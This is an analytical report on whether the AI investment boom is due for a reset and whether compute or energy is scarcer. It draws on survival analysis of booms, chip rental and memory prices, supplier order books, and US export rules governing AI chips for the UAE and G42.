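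Of the three, the spending measure is the fairest test of what Al Mubarak said, since Stanciuc's paraphrase applies the reset to the buildout. If the Nasdaq fell by 45% while the hyperscalers spent more each year, many people would credit him, but the buildout would not have reset. The reading and the size should be settled in advance. Otherwise, with three readings and two sizes, a forecaster has six ways to be right and can pick the best one afterwards.

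### What "due" adds

Suppose that a reset has the same chance, h, of starting in any year. The boom survives one year with probability 1 − h, and T years in a row with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance of a reset within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 20%, the chance of a fall is 36% within two years, 67% within five, 89% within ten and about 99% within twenty. Even if h is only 5%, the chance passes 90% within half a century. An undated forecast of a fall is therefore almost certain to come true, because the forecaster can wait as long as it takes. It would come true under nearly any theory of how booms work, so its success would not favour one theory over another.

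In this calculation, a boom's age doesn't affect its chance of ending. A boom that has lasted four years has a 36% chance of ending within the next two years, and so does one that has lasted ten, so there is no reason to call either of them "due".

The word "due" becomes informative if h rises. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points each year. The chance that the boom ends in its first two years is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or about 24%. If it survives to its fifth year, the chance that it ends in that year or the next is 1 − 0.70 × 0.65, or about 55%. Someone who knew that booms behaved like this would have good reason to say that an old one was due.

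Economists have looked for this pattern mostly in the wider economy, which Al Mubarak also called due for a reset. Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, used survival analysis, which insurers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. For American expansions since the Second World War, the risk of ending hardly changed as they aged. A 50-month-old expansion had about a 23% chance of ending within a year, and a statistical test could not rule out that the chance was the same at every age. Before the war, older expansions were more likely to end than younger ones. Rudebusch attributes the change mainly to governments and central banks now trying to keep expansions going.

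Portier and Beaudry (2019) reexamined much the same data in *Duration Dependence in US Expansions* and disagreed. They pointed out that Rudebusch had plotted the chance of a recession starting in the next month, and that an increase that looks tiny over a month looks much larger over a year. They fitted the same type of curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and above 1 if it rises with time. They estimated this parameter at 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 2.75. On this curve, the chance of a recession within a year rises from 16% for an expansion that is 10 quarters old to 33% at 40 quarters.

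When Portier and Beaudry dropped the assumption of a smooth curve, they found that an expansion's age had little effect on the chance of a recession until about 25 quarters. After that the risk rose steeply, and the chance of a recession within a year almost tripled between the sixth year and the ninth. The current American expansion began in spring 2020, so it was about 26 quarters old when Al Mubarak spoke. If they are right, the idea that the wider economy was becoming due has some merit. But both papers rely on only about a dozen expansions, and very few of those lasted long enough to show what happens after 25 quarters.

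The evidence on share prices is even less settled. Lunde and Timmermann (2000), in *Duration Dependence in Stock Prices*, found that the longer a bull market (a long period of rising prices) had lasted, the less likely it was to end. *Revisiting the duration dependence in the US stock market cycles* reports nearly the opposite from more than two centuries of American data. The chance of ending rose with age for 93% of bull markets, all but the very longest. Because these findings conflict, a market's age alone is a poor basis for calling it due for a reset.

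How far prices have risen seems to be a better guide. Greenwood and colleagues found 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. A crash followed in 21 of them. The chance of a crash was about 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% after 100 and 80% after 150. Crashes were also more likely when companies had issued a lot of new shares, and when newer firms' shares had risen faster than older firms'.

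These numbers would give "due" some content, but they are less useful for timing than they look. Even in the cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the test, and rose another 30% in between. Other industries kept rising for longer, such as health, whose shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. Average returns after a run-up were about the same as the market's, so an investor who sold every time would not have gained much. The 40 cases are also not fully independent, since four of them belong to the dotcom boom.

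Rising debt may also increase the risk. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions. Each has a reason to commit money early, and together they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. In the model, debt and circular financing make a bust more likely, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. This suggests that the yearly chance of a reset has risen with borrowing. It also counts against the pleasant winter, because a longer race should end worse. But these results come from a model fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, not from a record of actual busts.

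The lengths of earlier investment booms suggest that this one is not especially old. The six booms that Aldasoro and colleagues compare with AI lasted 6 to 11 years. AI-related construction started to matter for American growth in 2022, so a boom of similar length would end between 2028 and 2033. This is a very rough guide, because six booms in oil, mining, property and technology have little in common, and short booms rarely grow large enough for economists to study.

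BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom, and notes that in each case investment eventually reversed and a recession followed. This is a fair reason to expect a reset at some point, but a weaker reason to expect one soon. A list of famous booms also probably overrepresents those that ended badly.

Al Mubarak spoke of a cycle and a strong run for the global economy, so his argument for a reset rests on how long the run has lasted. Pointing to debt or valuations would have made his case stronger. He may well have had them in mind, but neither appears in the published account.

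### Forecasts with dates

Two forecasts from the Web Summit conference in Qatar in February 2026 show how a date makes a claim easier to check. Larry Li, founder of the venture capital firm Amino Capital, said of the bubble deflating that "it's just a matter of time", which can never be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. Andrey Khusid, who founded the software company Miro, called AI valuations "crazy" and expected them to normalise in the next two years, Fox Business reports. He did not say how far they would fall, but if they are still as high in February 2028, he will have been wrong.

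The Cerebral Valley poll in San Francisco, in which 80% saw a bubble, falls somewhere between the two. The timing, 2027 or later, is less clear than Newcomer's later account suggests. Newcomer's earlier *Nvidia Crises, Anthropic IPO & Off-the-Charts Demand Have the AI World in a Tizzy* attributes that timing only to "a majority", so some of the 80% may have expected trouble sooner.

"2027 or later" is more specific than "due" because it has a starting date. But it has no end date, so the only outcome it excludes is a deflation in the seven weeks between the summit and the end of 2026. Respondents who chose that answer took very little risk of being wrong. If the chance of a reset were a constant 20% a year, the chance of one in those seven weeks would be about 3%.

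At Newcomer's London summit in June, 51% of the 57 people who filled in a survey said that AI was in a bubble that would not burst that year, 5% said it was about to burst, and the rest saw no bubble (Newcomer's *CVAI London*). On the same assumption, the chance of a reset in the remaining half of the year was about 11%, so predicting that the bubble would last the year was somewhat riskier than at the San Francisco summit five months later. The share who saw a bubble was 56% in London and 80% in San Francisco. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the two summits drew different people, and neither audience was a random sample of the industry.

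## How to test whether compute is scarcer than energy

Al Mubarak's claim that compute is scarcer than energy is easier to check than his forecast of a reset, because it concerns the present. The usual way to compare scarcities is to look for the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output. Only more of that input would raise output.

Suppose that each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and that a company has two sites:

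| | Site A | Site B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on hand | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Power connected | 40 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW |
| Chips the power could run | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips running | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Site A has spare power, so it could run another thousand chips but has no use for another megawatt. Site B has the opposite problem, with more chips than it can power. The company as a whole has exactly enough power for its chips, but a third of them are idle. Moving 10,000 chips from B to A would fix this, if the company were free to move them. Abu Dhabi probably resembles Site A, partly because American chips need an export licence to get there, and parts of the United States resemble Site B. The question of which is scarcer may therefore have a clear answer for each place but not for the world as a whole.

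"Compute" is also ambiguous. It can mean chips alone or chips that are running, and the second sense includes the electricity they need. CoreWeave's Michael Intrator used it in the second sense in December 2025, when he attributed the bottleneck he saw to policy, physical infrastructure and energy (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave’s CEO sees a ‘violent change’*). Calling compute scarcer than energy makes sense only if compute means the hardware.

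### From a wafer to a working data centre

An AI processor starts as part of a silicon wafer, usually in a factory owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), a June overview from the investment firm Apollo, describes TSMC's capacity for the process behind many AI chips as close to fully used through at least 2027. New factories take years to build, and there are also long waits for the lithography machines they need.

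A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM. Making it takes up factory capacity that could otherwise produce ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers, so AI demand raises the price of both.

Server makers assemble the packaged chips with networking and optical parts. The servers go into a building that needs cooling, transformers, switchgear and either a grid connection or its own gas turbines. Then engineers have to make it all work, which xAI's Elon Musk called "incredibly hard" in a post that Mint reported in November 2026.

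The slowest step limits the pace of the rest, and which step is slowest can change. If memory makers caught up with demand next year, projects might instead be waiting for electrical transformers.

### Signs that compute is short

Rental prices for chips are the most useful published indicator, because they respond within days and reflect what customers actually bid. Rents normally fall as chips age, but by late October 2026 renting Nvidia's H200 cost 160% more than in January, its newer B200 120% more and its older H100 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the data company Ornn.

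The precise figures are uncertain. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives rises of 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100 from the same data. It may have confused rises with a different measure, because its figures span exactly the range, 9% to 143%, that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents exceeded what six years of steady depreciation would imply. This does not explain every difference. The sources also disagree about the start of the year. The Russian article reports that H100 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, while Apollo reports that they rose from about $1.85 an hour in late 2025 to $2.40 by March.

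Advertised prices are higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of H100 transactions, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. But H200 and B200 rents more than doubled, which is too large a rise for measurement problems to explain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest reading, for 28 November, of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. S&P Global Energy has since introduced daily price assessments for four Nvidia models, which should provide a better series for checking the claim in 2027.

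However, rents are a weak test of which is scarcer. A customer who rents a chip pays for one that already has electricity, so a shortage of either chips or power connections raises the rent. The price of electricity is also a poor guide to whether connections are short, because an operator could pay several times the normal price and still make money. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 2 kilowatts uses 20 cents of electricity an hour, about 2% of the B200's rent.

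Delivery times are a more specific test of which part is late. In China in October, a dealer could deliver H200 servers in about 20 days, and customers took 384 of them (about 3,000 chips) within roughly a week, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*. Apollo reports waits of several years for transformers. This comparison makes chips look easier to get than they are, because the dealer had already built servers to deliver, whereas most of the transformers still have to be made.

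Order books are a fairer comparison, since they cover future output on both sides:

- Memory: Micron had commitments for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments and said it could not see when supply and demand would balance, according to Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*. SK hynix said in October that its output was effectively sold out through 2029, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reports.
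- Processors: AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said "It is true that demand is higher than supply", and the company expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027.
- Optical parts: Coherent's chief executive said that 2027 was "basically booked out" and that customers were now booking 2028.
- Power equipment: GE Vernova and Siemens Energy had nearly sold out of gas turbines through 2029, according to Apollo.

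On this measure, memory and gas turbines look about equally scarce, which counts against the view that energy is not a worry. But "sold" is a loose term. SK hynix's claim includes demand still under negotiation, and the company has said only that signed long-term contracts cover more than 50% of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily also notes that both Korean companies say in their reports that contract volumes and delivery periods may change, and that Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of its supply commitments before it places formal orders.

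Memory prices are the best evidence that hardware is scarce in its own right. If electricity were data center builders' only constraint, they would have little reason to outbid phone makers for memory. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times its 2025 average. Spot prices for DRAM, paid for immediate sales outside long contracts, rose about eightfold between early 2025 and June 2026, according to Apollo. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the rise at "like 5x, 7x, something like that" in a Semafor talk reported by GamesRadar+ (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy..."*).

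Paul Bloch, co-founder of the data-storage company DDN, gave a rough guess of the effect on a whole project. He told Semafor in May 2026 that a large data-centre build that had cost $100 million five months earlier "probably costs $200 to $250 million today". At those prices, a fixed budget would buy 40% to 50% as much. Storage systems use a lot of memory, so Bloch may have been seeing the part of the market where prices rose fastest.

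Usage limits at AI companies are weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic customers were running into shortages in April, and Apollo mentions early signs of rationing in June without giving figures. But a company may also tighten limits to push customers towards a more expensive plan, and a limit doesn't show whether chips or power ran out.

Queues for grid connections are long, but they overstate demand. By the end of 2025, companies had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new loads, over twice the highest demand it had ever met. Much of that load will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build wherever they get a connection first.

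A count of chips sitting idle for lack of electricity would settle the question better than any of these, but companies don't publish one. The best-known anecdotes are a year old and suggest that power was scarcer than compute. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's problem was power, not a glut of compute, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. Bloomberg reported around the same time that two finished data centres in Santa Clara stood empty while they waited for electricity. Evidence of this kind would count against Al Mubarak's remark about energy.

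### Power in the United States and the Gulf

More recent evidence suggests that power is still a problem in North America. S&P Global reported on 20 November 2026 that power shortages, slow grid connections and local opposition were complicating data-centre construction, according to Mint. The investment bank UBS estimated that about 30% of the new US capacity expected in 2028 faces regulatory risk, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

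Investors also seem willing to pay for power connections themselves. Apollo says former bitcoin-mining companies are regaining value because they already have land, electricity and grid access. Their mining machines are useless for AI, so anyone buying such a site for AI mostly wants the connection.

Mint also gives a projection that the United States and Canada will add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre computing capacity in 2027, after about 8 gigawatts in 2026. This is harder to reconcile with a strict power limit. If power were the binding constraint everywhere, additions could grow by that much only if new power connections grew just as fast. If additions in 2027 turn out closer to 8 gigawatts than to 20 while chip makers keep selling everything they produce, that would be strong evidence that power or permits were the limit.

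The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres will use around 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Average demand would rise from about 55 gigawatts to 108, or roughly 14% a year. This projection assumes that someone supplies the power, so it shows how much has to be built, although people often cite such figures as proof of a coming shortage. More direct evidence of scarcity is BloombergNEF's forecast that the United States will be 19 gigawatts short by 2035, even with gas generators at the data centres.

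The claim that "energy is not a worry" fits the Gulf much better. Peng Xiao, the head of G42, said in October that American partners were coming to the UAE for compute "because we are able to deliver now", according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment* reported that 500 megawatts of this were due online in 2026.

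A rough calculation supports him on power. The roughly 35,000 chips that the US government approved for Stargate UAE in late 2025 would need about 70 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each, while 500 megawatts could power about 250,000. Later licences and chips brought in by American cloud companies would narrow the gap, but it is wide enough to suggest that chips were the binding constraint in Abu Dhabi for at least part of 2026.

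Bloch was less confident about the UAE. He told Semafor that progress there depended on suitable data centres, enough power, expertise and chips, "all of it at once." A G42 executive added that the conflict with Iran was deterring skilled workers from moving there. A country with plenty of gas and sunshine can still be short of substations and people who can run a cluster of chips.

These sources all have a commercial interest in the question. Peng Xiao sells capacity in Abu Dhabi. Matt Swalley of the storage company Vdura said in October that the UAE had the energy and that data storage "really is that bottleneck", according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). Prices and order books therefore deserve more weight than such statements, and they are good evidence that hardware is scarce almost everywhere. They do not justify extending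 Al Mubarak's lack of worry about energy to the global buildout, because so much of it is in the United States.

### How a shortage can end in a glut

Even if compute is as scarce as Al Mubarak thinks, a reset could follow. When goods are short, buyers often order more than they need, or order the same thing from several suppliers and plan to cancel the extras. Suppliers treat those orders as demand and expand. In 2001 the network-equipment maker Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory after shortages during a boom had led customers to place duplicate orders.

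Altman described a slightly different problem on 16 November 2026, at the same Semafor conference as Al Mubarak. He said that for a long time the industry had essentially one chip supplier, which could ask companies such as OpenAI what they expected to need and plan its factory orders accordingly. *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (格隆汇, 2026) reports this part of his remarks in Chinese. Now, he said, there were many chipmakers, all talking to the supply chain and "assuming that we’re going to buy all of their chips" (quoted by Duprey). Altman added that underlying demand was solid, but that OpenAI could not buy every supplier's full output and did not need to.

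Chipmakers can reserve too much capacity even if no customer orders the same chips twice. Suppose that AI companies want 10 million chips next year and that each of four chipmakers plans to sell them 5 million. Each plan looks reasonable because it assumes only half the market. Together, the four reserve factory space and memory for 20 million chips, and half of those have no buyer even though demand matches the customers' forecast.

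The overlap has probably become more likely as customers have become more flexible about which chips they use. Anthropic now runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and moves work between them, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. All four suppliers therefore have a reason to expect Anthropic's business, though none is guaranteed it.

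Altman had given a similar warning on 31 October, at a private meeting in South Korea with about 50 heads of Samsung companies. Amprazis (2026), in *Sam Altman*, connects the two warnings. 임 and 김 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 "AI 수요 중복 계산, 단기적 기복 있어"..삼성 사장단에 변동성 경고*, report that Altman said suppliers had double-counted demand, referring to the worries about neoclouds. He said only OpenAI and Anthropic were really driving large increases, so supply shocks and anxious periods were possible. He also named the chip supply chain and data-centre infrastructure as the biggest limits on AI for the next few years and asked for more investment in the supply chain.

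The two messages are compatible if the shortage comes first and the trouble later. They also make Altman's motives hard to read. OpenAI benefits when suppliers expand, because more chips mean lower prices, so a warning that might make suppliers hesitate goes somewhat against its interests. But reminding each supplier that OpenAI can do without it is an ordinary bargaining tactic.

Samsung publicly disagreed two days after the Semafor talk. Kim Yong-kwan, an executive in its chip division, said neoclouds were only about 8% of the market and did not significantly threaten AI's growth. This addresses a worry about neoclouds running out of money, but not Altman's main point that chipmakers are counting the same customers.

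A better reply is that demand would have to fall a long way before a surplus appeared. Su's statement about AMD supports this, and Jung Woo-sung, an analyst at LS Securities, told the Korean press that a near-term glut in memory was unlikely even if some data centres were late, because demand already exceeds supply. This is a good argument about 2027 but a weaker one about 2028 and 2029, when factories that companies are now planning will have opened.

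A revised forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis shows how a glut could arise without any fall in demand. The firm recently cut its forecast of companies' spending on AI processors in 2028 from $1.054 trillion to $758 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The new figure is still about 21% above its forecast of $627 billion for 2027. But a supply chain built for the earlier forecast would have nearly $300 billion of output to sell at a discount.

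Memory makers are especially exposed to this kind of error. Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis explains in The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026) that current output reflects demand forecasts from two years ago, which were too low. When forecasts are too high, the same delay leads to oversupply. If earlier cycles are a guide, Handy says, memory makers' gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters, though he does not think anyone can predict when.

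Rental prices could fall just as quickly. Ken Griffin of the hedge fund Citadel compared AI chips to airlines in October, because both cost little to run once bought. An owner with idle chips will therefore accept almost any rent above the running cost. The B200 rents for $9.52 an hour and uses perhaps 20 cents of electricity in that time, so its rent could fall a long way.

Compute buyers also have reasons to stop ordering suddenly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that if the company bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*). A company that takes this risk seriously will cut future orders at the first sign of slowing growth, well before its existing chips are idle.

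Lease prices are an early hint of whether customers expect scarcity to last. In October, a five-year lease on an H100 server in China cost 84,000 yuan a month, against 87,000 for a one-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Customers who expected the shortage to get worse would probably pay extra to lock in a price. But the gap is small, the two quotes come from different regions, and any chip will be less valuable in its fifth year than in its first.

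Data on paid use of AI models are also mixed. Use measured in tokens grew 79% from October to November, but the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before (EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026)). Demand for compute still seems to be growing very fast, but with spending growing more slowly, model companies may find it harder to pay for that compute. One month is too little to show a trend, and the average price may have fallen partly because customers switched to cheaper models.

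A shortage of power could cause the glut of chips. If a large share of the American data centres planned for 2028 are delayed because they can't get a grid connection, there will be nowhere to install the chips meant for them, and chipmakers will cut their orders for memory and wafers. Rents for chips that are already running could stay high, because working compute would still be scarce. Someone watching only rents would therefore miss the slump among hardware makers.

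## How US export rules limit the compute Abu Dhabi can get

Unlike a company in Texas, a company in Abu Dhabi that wants more advanced AI chips needs permission from the US government, as well as money and a place in the queue. The US restricts exports of these chips mainly to keep them away from China. Betting on the US technology stack was, in effect, a condition of that permission. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

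Abu Dhabi has few ways to spread this risk. It could buy from AMD or Qualcomm, but their chips need the same American approvals as Nvidia's, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). G42 also plans to install a very large chip that it developed with Cerebras (Saseendran, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*, 2026), but Cerebras is American too. The US government could therefore cut the emirate's supply of compute even when chips are plentiful.

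The worldwide shortage makes that decision more political, because American companies cannot install chips that go to Abu Dhabi. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited "US shortages of AI compute" when he objected to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The same objection would apply to the UAE if the shortage got worse.

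### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides whether to grant export licences. The company that wants to ship the chips normally applies for the licence. The process can take months and often runs late, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

In July 2026 BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

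- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and no end date.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Mubadala, which is state-owned, is not on the list, so a supplier would still need a licence to send it chips directly. BIS said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, which makes approval likely but not automatic.

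Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They consider American security and foreign policy, and how well the applicant has complied with export rules. An American company outside the eight also has to apply.

The chip exports that Washington approved in November 2025 depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment" for the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). In February 2026, G42 said it intended to go further. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking, verify end users and let American officials check that nobody was misusing its clusters in the UAE. The plan was voluntary, and it is unclear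 whether G42 has put it into operation.

The April deadline is the least certain part of the arrangement. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to stay on the list if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such language and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. The clause appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. Under the legal text, the approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, so G42 would probably need BIS to act even if it became a U.S. company.

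G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Mubadala is a G42 shareholder and Al Mubarak sits on G42's board, so he may have to help decide whether to give up control of the company to get more chips. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to keep its current status than to restructure for more chips.

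Politics was also a major reason for the July exemption. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in support of the United States, and BIS cited the UAE's role in the war. The UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes (Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*).

Critics also point to the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42. Days before the president's second inauguration, Tahnoon and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. MGX later used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the Commerce Secretary to testify about the July rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House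 denies any conflict of interest. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may be why Al Mubarak said he hoped a government of either party would be open to partnership.

### The campus and how much of it is running

G42 is leading the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, originally on a single site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest was still only planned in October, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

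Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. That figure is well below Fink's range of $50 billion to $75 billion for a gigawatt, so it may not include all the chips.

The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, and G42's forecasts for later capacity look too optimistic. In February its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that by the summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter. In August Greg Jasmin of Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centres, described progress on only the first two buildings, of 100 megawatts each. Both were enclosed and workers were installing equipment, and Jasmin still expected to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). There seems to be no public confirmation that any of this capacity was running by 5 December.

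The campus's electricity needs also qualify Al Mubarak's remark that energy is not a worry. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including about 3 in data centres. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would need nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, and the whole campus about 44, or a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption.

That supply still has to be built. One project, due in 2027, combines solar panels and batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night, and state-backed companies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. If both served only the campus, they would cover two of its five gigawatts. The UAE's main advantage is probably speed, because the state plans power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

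### Chips promised, approved and delivered

| Date | Step | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| By 2025 | US–UAE understanding on imports of advanced Nvidia chips | Up to 500,000 a year |
| November 2025 | Washington approves exports for Stargate UAE | About 35,000 |
| 8 May 2026 | UAE ambassador confirms the first delivery | Not disclosed |
| 10 July 2026 | G42 and Core42 no longer need licences | No cap |
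| 6 April 2027 | Their exemption expires unless BIS acts | |

i24NEWS's *واشنطن تزود الإمارات بأحدث رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the figure of 500,000 chips a year. At 2 kilowatts each, every year's chips would need about a gigawatt of new power, so the understanding matches the size of the campus. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved in 2025 were 7% of one year's allowance.

On 6 May 2026 Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a conference that none of the promised chips had arrived, which Adamson took as a sign of hesitancy in Washington (Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026)). Two days later the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived. Adamson was still right that delivery had been slow, as the two governments had announced the campus a year earlier, during President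 Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi.

Neither government has published a count of deliveries since then. The July exemption makes deliveries harder to estimate, because licence approvals no longer show how many chips G42 may buy.

The exemption also makes American licences a less likely explanation for Al Mubarak's remark about compute. In December 2025 licences were an obvious reason for the shortage in Abu Dhabi, because Washington had approved far fewer chips than the first stage of Stargate UAE could power. By November 2026 G42 had been free to buy chips for four months. If compute was still the biggest problem there, the cause was more likely the worldwide shortage, unfinished buildings, or doubt about what would happen after April.

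Aidan Millar, Mubadala's head of AI enablement, said in December 2025 that local computing capacity was a bottleneck for the fund's use of AI, Semafor reported. Mubadala needs the capacity to be inside the UAE for compliance reasons, so chips in another country are a poor substitute. Core42 is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts, which helps G42's business but not customers that must keep their work in the UAE.

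Millar expected Mubadala to be among the first users of Stargate UAE. This is hard to reconcile with Al Muhairi's statement the same month that the chip approvals unlocked nothing for the fund, unless he meant only chips that Mubadala might buy directly.

### What changed in November 2026

On 16 November, the day Al Mubarak spoke, BIS released a rule against a common way around chip controls. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them abroad. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other restricted countries.

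BIS set the limit at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 2 kilowatts each, they would use 1.5 megawatts, less than 1% of the power capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. A large data centre could therefore exceed the limit by serving a group of Chinese customers too small to matter commercially.

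The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that starts providing restricted access later needs permission, and centres that were already providing it have 90 days to get a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That gives them until 17 February 2027. Suppliers must obtain records of how a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the centre refuses to provide them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

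G42 should have few Chinese customers to lose, given what the UAE promised Washington. But it hopes to sell AI services to a region of about four billion people, so it will have to check many foreign companies, including any that train models for Chinese companies.

The UAE's position seems to have changed little, because the July rule already contained a licence requirement for the country, with an exemption for approved companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) nevertheless lists that requirement among the later rule's new measures. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil lost more, because most buyers there now need licences.

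On 20 November, the same week as Nvidia's leadership crisis, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, The National reported. The effect on Abu Dhabi would depend on details he has not given. Because G42 is building Stargate UAE, the American companies that use it might escape a tax on construction but not one on foreign computing capacity. If G42 became an American company to keep its chips, the tax could apply to it too, because it would be building data centres overseas.

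Meanwhile, the UAE was trying to look like a safe partner. In January it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and in November it and eight other US partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. A pledge is easy to make, and the customer records required under the new rule will better show whether the UAE keeps it.

### The risk from Iran

Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. This especially affects organisations that have to keep their data in the country, since they may not be able to store a copy abroad.

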